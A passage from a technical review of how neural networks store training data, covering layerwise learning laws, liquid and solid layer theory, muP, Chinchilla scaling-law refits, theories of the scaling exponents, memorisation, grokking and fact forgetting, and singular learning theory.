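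For nonlinear networks, Tansley and colleagues give counterexamples in which the network fits the training data arbitrarily well but the ansatz fails. A good fit doesn't guarantee the ansatz because rescaling a ReLU neuron in the first layer changes the left side of the equation but not the right. If the ansatz holds, training must have selected suitable scales. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) trace the correlation to how gradient descent's weight changes interact with the signals entering each layer's neurons. They can calculate its early development from simple statistics of the inputs and labels. Simon and colleagues still consider the available explanations partial.

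Another regularity concerns the activations instead of the weights. As an image classifier processes its input, examples of the same class move closer together relative to the distance between classes. He and Su (2023) found that each layer often improves this separation by about the same factor. If D₀ is the spread within classes relative to the distance between them at the start, and each layer multiplies it by ρ, then after l layers

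Dₗ ≈ ρˡD₀

With ρ = ½, four layers reduce the relative spread to one sixteenth. Each layer makes the same proportional contribution, as in the linear network, but the first layer makes the largest absolute reduction. Simon and colleagues say this pattern is common but not universal. They also cite a similar law that He and Su found in large language models in 2025. Each layer multiplies a measure of next-token prediction error by roughly the same factor ρ, so the error after l layers is about ρˡ times its starting value.

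These laws describe how far the computation has progressed after each layer, not how much training data the layer stores. Two layers could reduce the error by the same factor even if one applied a grammatical rule and the other recalled thousands of names. Researchers have to test the layers for particular facts or memorised examples to tell them apart.

### A theory in which the middle layers are nearly free

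A theory from statistical physics predicts a much less even division. The physicist Hajime Yoshino considered all the weight settings that let a deep network satisfy its training set, and asked how much freedom the weights typically have in each layer. In his theory, the data tightly constrain the layers near the input and output but leave the middle layers largely free. The constrained layers are analogous to a solid and the free layers to a liquid.

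The data determine the network's inputs and required outputs, but not the values in between. The middle layers can therefore represent an example in many ways, as long as later layers turn the representation into the right answer. If M is the number of training examples and N is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, the theory predicts that the thickness of the solid region grows in proportion to ln(M/N). Each doubling of the number of examples should therefore thicken the region by the same amount.

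In *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulations. Their networks had ten layers, with 5 to 40 neurons in each hidden layer, and learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They trained the networks at a very low temperature using molecular dynamics, a method for simulating moving atoms, instead of gradient descent. Both the weights and the activations for each training image could change, and the energy rose when a neuron's activation differed from the value implied by its inputs and weights.

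After some training, Huang and colleagues copied a network, gave the copies different random velocities and let them continue separately. They then measured how similar the copies' activations remained in each layer. They counted a layer as liquid if the average similarity fell below about 0.37, where zero means unrelated activations. The copies' activations quickly diverged in the middle layers but stayed similar near the input and output, and the weights showed a similar pattern. The networks still reached about 98% accuracy on new images. In one set of simulations, extending a network beyond ten layers added only liquid layers.

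The boundary between liquid and solid layers was consistent with the predicted logarithm, but this is a weak test because it rests on only four widths, all with 2,000 images. When Huang and colleagues varied the number of images at a fixed width, the layers changed less than when they varied the width. This conflicts with the theory for random data, in which only the ratio M/N matters. They attribute the difference partly to the similarity between images of the same digit, which makes each additional image add less than one full constraint.

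The noisy-weight code from earlier needs few bits to describe a weight that can take almost any value, so the theory seems to imply that most of the stored information is near the input and output. But the middle weights may be free to vary only together. In the earlier two-weight network, w1 could have either sign as long as w2 matched it, and the pair still stored one bit. Replacing the weights of a single liquid layer with random ones, without changing its neighbours, would probably ruin the network's predictions.

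Solid layers don't store what is learned from data in fixed locations either. Even in these layers, the weights of networks trained from different starting weights were much less similar than those of copies of the same network. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that neurons can be reordered within a layer without changing what the network computes.

### Why the two theories disagree

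The linear theory gives every layer an equal share, while Yoshino's theory gives the outer layers most of the constraints. They differ partly because the linear theory measures how strongly each layer amplifies a pattern, whereas Yoshino's "solid" and "liquid" describe how much a layer can vary while the network still fits the data. A middle layer of a linear network can have an equal share of the strength and still be free in Yoshino's sense, because rotating its hidden directions doesn't change the network's output if the neighbouring layers rotate to match.

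The theories also cover different sets of networks. Gradient flow from a balanced start gives the four layers strengths of 2, 2, 2 and 2, which multiply to the pattern's strength of 16. Strengths of 4, 4, 1 and 1 would produce the same output, so a theory that covers all the weights that fit the data has to include them too. The equal shares therefore result from the training path, which Yoshino's theory doesn't describe.

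The theories' remaining assumptions make it hard to say which better describes a language model. The exact solution for linear networks requires uncorrelated inputs. Yoshino's calculation has nonlinear neurons, but it assumes structureless random inputs and very wide layers, and it neglects correlations that arise from loops in the network's connections. Neither theory includes skip connections or attention, and natural text violates both theories' assumptions about the data.

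### Keeping every layer learning as networks get wider

Developers can control how much each layer changes even without a theory of what it will store. The *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, is a set of rules for choosing the starting weights and step sizes so that every layer continues to learn as the network gets wider. Simon and colleagues describe the general form of the step size as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

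where η₀ is a constant that developers tune, and theory supplies the exponent c for each type of layer.

The exponents come from counting how many small changes add up. Consider a network with n neurons in each hidden layer, output weights of size about 1/n, and a fixed number of inputs. Each hidden neuron's influence on the output, and therefore its error signal, is also about 1/n. A step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes each weight in a middle layer by η times the neuron's error signal times the weight's input, which is about η/n. On the same example, each neuron sums n such changes, so its activation changes by about n × η/n = η. The step size can therefore stay the same as the network gets wider.

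A neuron in the first layer sums over a fixed number of inputs, so its activation changes by only about η/n, and the layer's step size must grow in proportion to n. The output sums n changes that lack this factor of 1/n, so the last layer's step size must shrink in proportion to 1/n. When the width doubles, μP therefore doubles the first layer's step size, keeps the middle layers' the same and halves the last layer's. Adam needs different powers of n because it already rescales the gradients.

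Without such rules, some layers can almost stop learning. Suppose the output weights have the more common size of 1/√n and every layer uses the same step size. The step size must then shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the output from changing too much. In a network 100 times as wide, each step would change the activations in the middle layers by one tenth as much, and those in the first layer by one thousandth as much.

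In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, researchers trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text. Under the standard rules, the best step size fell as the models got wider, but under μP it stayed nearly constant. Developers can therefore tune the step size on a small model and use it for a much larger one. But the theory applies to the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why this works so well at the widths developers use.

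μP controls the size of the updates but not their content, which comes from the error signals and the inputs to each layer. Its exponents would be the same for a model trained on chess games as for one trained on legal contracts, and they give no indication of which layer will learn the rules of castling.

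## What do scaling laws reveal about how data is absorbed?

Before training a large language model, developers can usually predict its final loss from its number of parameters and the number of tokens it will train on. They fit the formula to results from earlier models, but it describes such a wide range of models that a theory of how training data is distributed across parameters should reproduce it. Several theories do, but they disagree about what a network uses its parameters for.

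### The loss formula

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss of language models falls as a power law when the model, the dataset or the amount of computation grows. Under a power law, each doubling of one quantity multiplies another by the same factor. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a single formula to size and data together:

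loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what comes next in a text. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

Their published fit was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures, then fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published exponents made the errors worse. The faulty fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their own model, Chinchilla, on 20. The corrected formula is

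loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives the loss in nats. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, so at 20 tokens per parameter it read 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974 nats

or about 2.85 bits per token. Only 8% of this comes from the model's limited size and data. Halving the size term would take about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data term about 6.7 times as many tokens. Chinchilla itself is several times larger than the models in the fit, so even this calculation is an extrapolation.

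The formula also shows how to divide a fixed computing budget. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use 1% fewer tokens. That lowers the size term by about a percent of itself and raises the data term by about b percent. The best division is where the two changes cancel:

a × size term = b × data term

For Chinchilla, the two sides of the equation are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so its split of compute between model size and data was almost exactly right. As compute budgets increase, model size and data should grow at about the same rate, because a and b are so similar.

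The size exponent a is fairly well established, but the data exponent b is not. Hoffmann and colleagues reported about 0.28, and Besiroglu and colleagues 0.37. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) uses 217 points from the same collection of runs and gets 0.44 or 0.46, depending on whether the fit uses the loss or its logarithm. The original models' parameter counts are also in some doubt, though *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main conclusions hold under three ways of counting them. A theoretical derivation of b is therefore hard to test, because the measured value can change by more than half depending on the fitting method.

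### One average for the whole model

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a test set, and very different models can have the same average. The corrected formula predicts that a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would match Chinchilla's loss, with fewer than a third as many parameters and nearly twelve times as much training text.

A model's average loss doesn't show which tokens it predicts well. A drop of 0.01 nats could come from improving every token slightly, or from improving one token in a hundred by 1 nat. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average.

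The formula also leaves out most memorisation. A telephone number that appears on only one web page can take up 33 bits of a model's capacity without improving its predictions on new text.

The formula does allow a rough estimate of how much general knowledge a model has taken from its data. Imagine a sender who transmits the training text token by token to a receiver, while both train identical models on the tokens sent so far. Each token costs as many bits as the models' current loss on it. If the receiver had started with the finished model, each token would have cost only the final loss. The difference over the whole run is the price of building up the model's knowledge, and the formula puts it at

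D × data term × b/(1 − b)

For Chinchilla, this is about 61 billion nats (88 billion bits), or about 1.25 bits per parameter. That is somewhat less than the 2 to 4 bits per parameter that small models held in the capacity experiments. The estimate is crude because the formula describes finished training runs, not the halfway point of a longer run. It is also a total, so it would be the same whether the knowledge were stored in one layer or in all of them.

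### Dividing a surface into regions

Sharma and Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on the geometry of the data. Photographs of one face in changing light have thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways, so they lie near a surface with few dimensions inside a much larger space. Suppose that the surface has d dimensions and that N parameters let the network divide it into about N regions. Each region then has a width of about N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat piece to each region, its error there is roughly proportional to the square of the width, and a squared-error loss is proportional to the fourth power:

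loss − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.35 would mean a surface of 11 or 12 dimensions. Halving the width of every region on such a surface takes thousands of times as many regions, so progress is slow. According to Michaud and colleagues, Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data. More examples cover the surface more densely, so each new input is closer to its nearest example.

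If this account is right, each example mainly affects the model's behaviour on similar inputs, and a larger model stores a finer version of the same function. The account is hard to test on text because a prediction requires a value of d obtained independently of the scaling curve. Michaud and colleagues also mention that the dimension of the data may be the wrong number to use. If the network can compute its answer in small steps, the relevant number may be the largest number of inputs to any one step, which could be much smaller.

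### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues propose instead that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law, the loss does too.

Rank the skills by frequency, and let the share of tokens that need skill k be

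p(k) = k^−(1+a)/Z

where Z makes the shares add up to one. Suppose each token needs exactly one skill and costs h bits without it and l bits with it. A model that has learned the n most frequent skills has an average loss of

l + (h − l) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

For large n, an integral approximates the sum in brackets. The integral of k^−(1+a) from n to infinity is n^(−a)/a, so

loss − l ≈ (h − l)/(aZ) × n^(−a)

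The last step is to find how many skills a model learns. If each skill takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for n = N/c of them. Substituting this gives

loss − l ∝ N^(−a)

When data is the limit, suppose a model needs τ examples of a skill before it learns it. A dataset of D tokens contains about D × p(k) examples of skill k, so the rarest skill it can learn is the one for which D × p(n) = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(1+a)), and therefore

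loss − l ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

With a = 1, for example, a model with a hundred times as many parameters holds a hundred times as many skills, and its excess loss falls to a hundredth. But a model trained on a hundred times as much data learns only ten times as many skills, because most of the new text repeats common ones, and its excess loss falls only to a tenth. The data exponent is the same for a single pass through the data if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. Hutter had derived this exponent in 2021 from a simpler model in which one example is enough to learn a skill.

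Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly, close to the predicted power laws.

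Language models fit the theory less well. The loss on some tokens drops suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens need many skills, although Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which derives the power law of frequencies instead of assuming it, suggests that networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel.

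To look for skills directly, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped those with similar gradients. They reasoned that predictions that rely on the same parameters should have gradients that point in similar directions. One group contained predictions of the next number in a numbered sequence, and many others were equally coherent. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08.

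The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they count this as agreement, but it is weak evidence. Their prediction uses an exponent of 0.083, which they got by treating the whole loss as a power law. The formula that first subtracts E has an exponent of 0.35, which would predict a slope of −1.35 and fit the measurement just as well.

The relation between the two exponents is a stricter test. With a = 0.348, the theory gives a data exponent of 0.258, but the corrected fit gives 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02, and the later fits are even further from the theory. Hoffmann and colleagues' original values, 0.339 and 0.285, were much closer, so correcting the fit weakened the agreement with the theory. The mismatch may come from the assumption that parameters and data limit learning separately. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks in fact learn more from the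 same data.

### Overlapping features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from the fact that a language model has to represent far more tokens and concepts than its internal vectors have entries (the model's width, m). It can do so if the vectors representing these tokens and concepts overlap, which is called superposition, but each active feature then slightly interferes with the others.

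The size of the disturbance follows from geometry. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in m dimensions they average 1/m. For the same reason, the squared overlap between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/m. If the loss comes from these overlaps, doubling the width m halves the excess loss, however frequent the features are.

Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct artificial data, and used weight decay to control how many features it represented. With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features. The loss then depended on the features' frequencies, with the same exponent as in the theory of separate skills. With weak or negative weight decay, the network represented all the features, but their representations overlapped, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many different frequency distributions.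 The loss fell faster if a few features were far more common than the rest. Liu and colleagues explain these results with geometry and approximations but have not solved the model exactly.

They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the matrix that turns a model's final vector into scores for each token, the average squared overlap between the tokens' vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The fitted exponent for how loss falls with width was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 for the Chinchilla models, using the fact that the number of parameters grew as about the 2.5th power of the width.

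According to this account, each feature is spread over directions it shares with many others, and a larger model mainly stores the same features with less interference rather than adding new skills or finer regions.

### Does the data determine the exponents?

In the theories of regions and skills, different data should give different exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), however, argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the same exponents apply to all current language models, and that data and architecture mostly change the constants in front.

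Their version adds a term for depth. They argue that the layers of a language model do similar work and average out one another's errors, so the loss from limited depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers. At a fixed width-to-depth ratio, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so a loss inversely proportional to width falls as N^(−1/3). They also derive an exponent of 1/3 for training time from how gradients shrink as a model's predictions become confident. In a single pass through the data, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent is also 1/3. If they are right, the number of training steps, rather than the amount of unique text, often limits a model, and repeating data could lower the loss further.

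The formula with both exponents fixed at 1/3 fits the results well for both Chinchilla and Farseer, an independent family of models. Liu and Gore point out that the reported data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 are both close to 1/3. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* gives 0.44 to 0.46, which is not close. When such different exponents can all describe one set of runs, a good fit only modestly supports any of them.

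*High-Dimensional Statistics* reports the reverse pattern, in which fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the architecture. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, also find that the data matters in a model they can solve exactly. The model predicts each token from the one before, using fixed random vectors of limited width. Its loss depends on the width, the vocabulary size and how steeply token frequencies fall, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of natural text. But a model that uses only the previous token is very different from a transformer.

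### An exponent derived from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two exponents measured in text, β and γ. The correlation between two tokens falls roughly as r^(−β), where r is the distance between them. The conditional entropy of the next token, which is the uncertainty that remains given the context, falls towards a floor as the context gets longer. With r tokens of context, the gap above that floor shrinks roughly as r^(−γ).

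A finite dataset contains chance correlations, whose size is about 1/√D for D tokens. A model can learn to use a token at distance r only if the real correlation is larger than this noise:

r^(−β) > D^(−1/2), which means r < D^(1/(2β))

More data therefore lets the model make use of longer contexts. If it quickly learns everything useful within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that a context of that length leaves:

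loss − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by about 20%.

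They then trained transformers in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents depended on how many points of the learning curve they fitted. The exponents' 95% intervals overlapped with the predicted range for the first 8 points on WikiText and for up to 10 of the first 12 on TinyStories. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should change with the amount of data. When they rescaled these loss curves by the measured β and γ, the curves nearly coincided, which is less likely to happen by chance than a single matching slope.

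The prediction has no parameters fitted to the learning curve, but it still depends on trained models. Counting word sequences can't give the uncertainty for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of models trained on the largest datasets. Transformers and a quite different architecture gave consistent values, which suggests that γ describes the text.

They also assume that the model learns to use nearby tokens quickly. In their GPT-2-style models, the loss at context lengths of up to 12 tokens did improve faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. Kernel methods include the lazy networks for which theorists can calculate each example's contribution.

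In these experiments the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models are trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. Two other studies address whether the power law for context continues that far. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that models' uncertainty about books keeps falling as context grows, by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token between 16 tokens and about 100 kilobytes, with no preferred scale. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) finds that for Qwen and Llama models the early decline is faster than a power law. The power law therefore looks roughly right over long distances but not exact.

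The predicted exponents are also about half the 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The two results may still be compatible, because the texts differ and Cagnetta and colleagues fitted power laws to losses without first subtracting a floor such as E. But the difference means nobody has shown that the theory works for a large model trained on web text.

Simon and colleagues credit this work as recent progress but conclude that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents in realistic settings. They also think the observed values don't look like simple fractions, which conflicts with Liu and Gore's 1/3. Cagnetta and colleagues do make a prediction for the narrower case of small transformers limited by data, but it doesn't cover the size exponent, so it has no bearing on how a network uses its parameters.

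### Measurements inside a model

To decide between explanations based on regions, skills and overlapping features, researchers need to look at individual features instead of the average loss. They could train models of several widths on the same text and measure each model's error separately on many features or skills of known frequency.

If models learn separate skills, doubling the width should leave the common ones almost unchanged and the rarest ones still missing, while the model gains a band of skills in between. If features overlap, doubling the width should roughly halve the errors caused by interference for both common and moderately rare features. A finer division into regions would also produce gradual improvement almost everywhere, so the errors alone wouldn't distinguish it from overlap.

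To test between those two explanations, researchers could subtract from a token's internal vector the parts that come from other features' overlaps, then let the model finish its prediction. If interference causes the excess loss, this should remove most of it. If the cause is a coarse fit to one region of the data, the correction should help very little, and the errors should be largest where the correct answer changes quickly from one input to the next.

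The available measurements fall short of this. Michaud and colleagues' token-by-token curves are mostly gradual, which counts somewhat against separate skills, but they had only one training run at each size and couldn't rule out noise in the sudden drops. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps between the output vectors of tokens, not between the more abstract concepts inside the network, and they didn't remove the overlaps to see whether the loss fell. The full experiment would need a reliable list of a model's features, but Simon and colleagues consider the formal definition of a feature an open problem.

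## When during training is data absorbed?

Scaling laws treat every token the same, whether it appears at the start or end of training. Experiments that track individual sequences and facts suggest that timing matters a great deal. A model that has already memorised a lot can memorise something new after far fewer exposures, but may forget it before training ends.

### Models get better at memorising

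In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. Random bits have no pattern, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. The kth most common sequence had a probability proportional to 1/k, so the most common one appeared 1,000 times as often as the thousandth. Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

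The number of memorised sequences grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Models with 12 layers memorised about one sequence per 100 parameters, or 1 bit per parameter, and models with one attention layer and a small MLP memorised about half as much. Most earlier estimates were between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, but the count here leaves out whatever the models knew about sequences below the 90% threshold. Training was also comparatively short. The rarest sequence appeared only about 40 times in a 12-layer model's run, and the loss was still falling slowly at the end.

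Surprisingly, the models needed fewer presentations to memorise rare sequences than common ones. In the 12-layer models, the number needed fell roughly as k^(−0.7), where k is the sequence's frequency rank. A sequence of rank 1,000 is 100 times as rare as one of rank 10, but the model needed only about 1/25 as many presentations to memorise it, so it did so about four times as late, not 100 times. Since models memorise rare sequences later in training, Nguyen and colleagues infer that models store more from each presentation as training goes on. They call this meta-memorisation.

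To estimate how quickly this ability grows, let r(t) be the number of bits that one presentation adds at step t, and R(t) the sum of r up to that step. A sequence with probability p(k) gets that share of the presentations, so the model memorises it when

p(k) × R(t) ≈ 100 bits

Suppose r(t) grows as t^β, which makes R(t) grow as t^(β+1). If the number of presentations needed falls as k^(−α) and p(k) is proportional to 1/k, then

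β = α/(1 − α)

The 12-layer models had α ≈ 0.7, which gives β ≈ 2.3, and the one-layer models had α ≈ 0.85, which gives β ≈ 5.7. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the bits stored per presentation by about 5 in the 12-layer models and about 50 in the one-layer models. These values are rough because a small change in α changes β a lot when α is close to 1. Within each type of model, the exponent was about the same at every size, but the growth continued for longer in larger models.

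In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested meta-memorisation directly by replacing all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

### Attention reads, the MLP stores

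After another 40,000 steps on the new sequences, the one-layer models had forgotten the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues then combined the final attention weights with MLP weights saved just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance. The old MLP weights must therefore have held information about the old sequences that later training had overwritten.

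The earlier theorem about factual recall allows either attention or MLP blocks to store facts, so this experiment gives some evidence of where training puts them. But it doesn't show that the MLP stored everything. The researchers say only that the hybrid's accuracy was above chance, and they didn't test the opposite combination of old attention weights and a new MLP.

The attention weights seem to hold the skill that carries over to new sequences. Nguyen and colleagues showed the models 1,000 new sequences and trained a linear classifier to identify each one from the models' internal signals. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with the attention outputs, but less than half the time with the MLP outputs. The attention heads had learned to read particular positions in a sequence, which gives the MLP a usable label for any sequence, old or new. When the researchers froze the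 attention weights and trained only the MLP on new sequences, it learned them better if the attention outputs were easier to tell apart. They also cite Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who found that attention circuits develop before MLP blocks begin to store facts.

Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the faster relearning in a simplified associative memory, in which a few attention heads pass a limited amount of information to a store of sequences. More heads can pass on more information, which would explain why larger models memorise faster. They haven't derived β from the architecture. The growth law might also differ for natural text, where a model can also reduce its loss by learning patterns.

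### Memorising and generalising compete

When data has a pattern, a network can memorise the examples or learn the rule behind them. Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorise first and learn the rule later, answering every training example correctly long before they can answer new ones. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports that small transformers with more than enough capacity to memorise their training set often generalised immediately. This is surprising given Morris and colleagues' finding that models memorise until they are full. The transformers learned division modulo a prime p from half of all possible problems. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or roughly 43,000 bits in total. At the capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter given earlier for these models, about 55,000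 parameters should be enough to memorise it. Across the primes tested, grokking, in which a model memorises its training set long before it generalises, began only in models larger than those that generalised immediately.

The researchers explain this as a race. They measured how long each model took to memorise random labels with the same number of bits, and how long it took to generalise on the real task. The memorisation time was roughly

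12 × e^(11.1f) epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the training data and f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. If the dataset fills half the capacity, memorising takes about 3,100 epochs, but if it fills a tenth, memorising takes only 37. Generalisation also gets faster in larger models, but less steeply, so above a certain size the model memorises first.

Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal almost perfectly predicted the order in which grokking appeared (rank correlation 0.988), though grokking began in models about a third smaller than predicted. The fitted curves also implied that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was approximately right: some models did at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

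Both studies found that larger models memorise the same data faster. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to attention that carries more information, while the grokking study attributes it to the dataset taking up a smaller share of the model's capacity. Both explanations could be true. The grokking formula is a fitted curve, and its constants need recalibrating for each task and training setup.

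### How language models acquire and lose facts

In natural text, a fact may reappear after millions of unrelated tokens. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), researchers in 2024 occasionally inserted fictional facts into pretraining and found that each exposure added some knowledge, which then decayed. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) credits Chang and colleagues (2024), among others, with establishing this pattern of acquisition and forgetting.

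*Train Once, Answer All* also estimates how much repetition overcomes the forgetting. During the pretraining of a model with about a billion parameters, an algorithm adjusted how much of four fictional texts to insert, based on how well the model had learned them. For the model to retain the facts in one text, about 0.003% of the training tokens had to come from that text.

*LMEnt* (2025) followed another model of about this size through pretraining and found that it kept learning some facts and losing others. How often a fact appeared did not fully explain whether the model learned or kept it, and the researchers suggest that when the fact first appeared may also matter. The model acquired facts fastest in the last interval of training, when the step size was smallest. A possible reason is that smaller steps disturb less of what the model has already stored, but the experiment didn't test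 this.

Loss can be a poor guide to these changes. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports training a LoRA adapter on a pretrained one-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 100 passes over a set of documents. The model's predictions of the text improved until they levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. In similar experiments, models repeatedly learned and forgot facts about common entities, and never learned some facts about rare ones.

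*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that models learned facts faster during fine-tuning if they already partly knew them from pretraining. It found no evidence that this partial knowledge prevented forgetting. The main protection against forgetting was to keep showing the model the fact.

*FictionalQA* (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that repeating a text reliably makes a model more likely to reproduce it, and that larger models need fewer repeats. But too much repetition can make the model worse overall, and removing duplicates from the training data often improves it. The order of the data can matter too. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* cites experiments in which seeing questions and answers about some facts during pretraining helped a model memorise other facts. Seeing them only in the later stage that teaches the model to follow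 instructions did not help.

### A Bayesian theory of learning in stages

None of these studies derives the timing of learning from first principles. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed with his students and collaborators, does so for an idealised Bayesian learner. This learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as it sees more examples, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single setting. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is its average loss on those examples in nats.

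Because many settings give nearly the same predictions, it is more useful to consider the total probability of a region around a low-loss setting w*. This probability is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give Watanabe's approximation for large n:

F ≈ n L(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

plus terms that remain bounded as n grows. The first term is the total loss on the data. The second is a penalty for complexity, where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. The third is a smaller correction that depends on another property of the region, its multiplicity m.

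λ is defined using the volume of the set of weight settings near w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. In the limit of small ε, halving ε divides this volume by 2^λ. For a single weight with loss ½(w − 1)², the width of the set is proportional to √ε, so halving ε divides the width by √2 and λ = ½. With d independent weights of this kind, λ = d/2. We can therefore think of 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

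This number can be much smaller than the actual number of parameters. The earlier toy network a × b × x outputs 1 for the input 1 whenever ab = 1. Moving along this curve doesn't change the network's output, so λ is ½ instead of 1, and the two weights count as one effective parameter. In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives a similar example, in which a model has ten parameters but its loss is a sum of eight squares, so λ = 4.

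The learning coefficient, λ, is closely related to the code length that Feder and colleagues assign to all sufficiently good settings together. This code length grows by about λ bits each time the tolerance halves. Rescaling a neuron multiplies all the relevant volumes by the same factor, so it doesn't change the coefficient. This avoids one of the problems with counting bits weight by weight.

The free-energy formula predicts when a Bayesian learner will adopt a more complex solution. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 nats per example lower than solution A, but a coefficient 5 higher. After 1,000 examples, B's lower loss gives it an advantage of 10 nats, but its extra complexity adds a penalty of about 35 nats, so nearly all the probability is on A. The advantage and the penalty balance at about 4,200 examples. By 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 nats and the penalty is only 46, so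 nearly all the probability is on B. Deep linear networks also learn in steps, but they do so because stronger patterns grow faster.

In the interview, Murfet acknowledges that the formula doesn't guarantee jumps in real systems, because the terms it leaves out could matter. He also says it is unclear whether such jumps are relevant to very large models. In language models with 3 million parameters, his group found four or five stages of training that are mostly invisible in the loss curve. The models first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then longer phrases. They then developed attention heads that look at the previous token, and later induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

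### Complexity measured head by head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied the coefficient to single parts of a network. They froze all the weights outside one attention head and measured how much that head's weights could vary before the loss rose. They could also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, instead of on all the training data.

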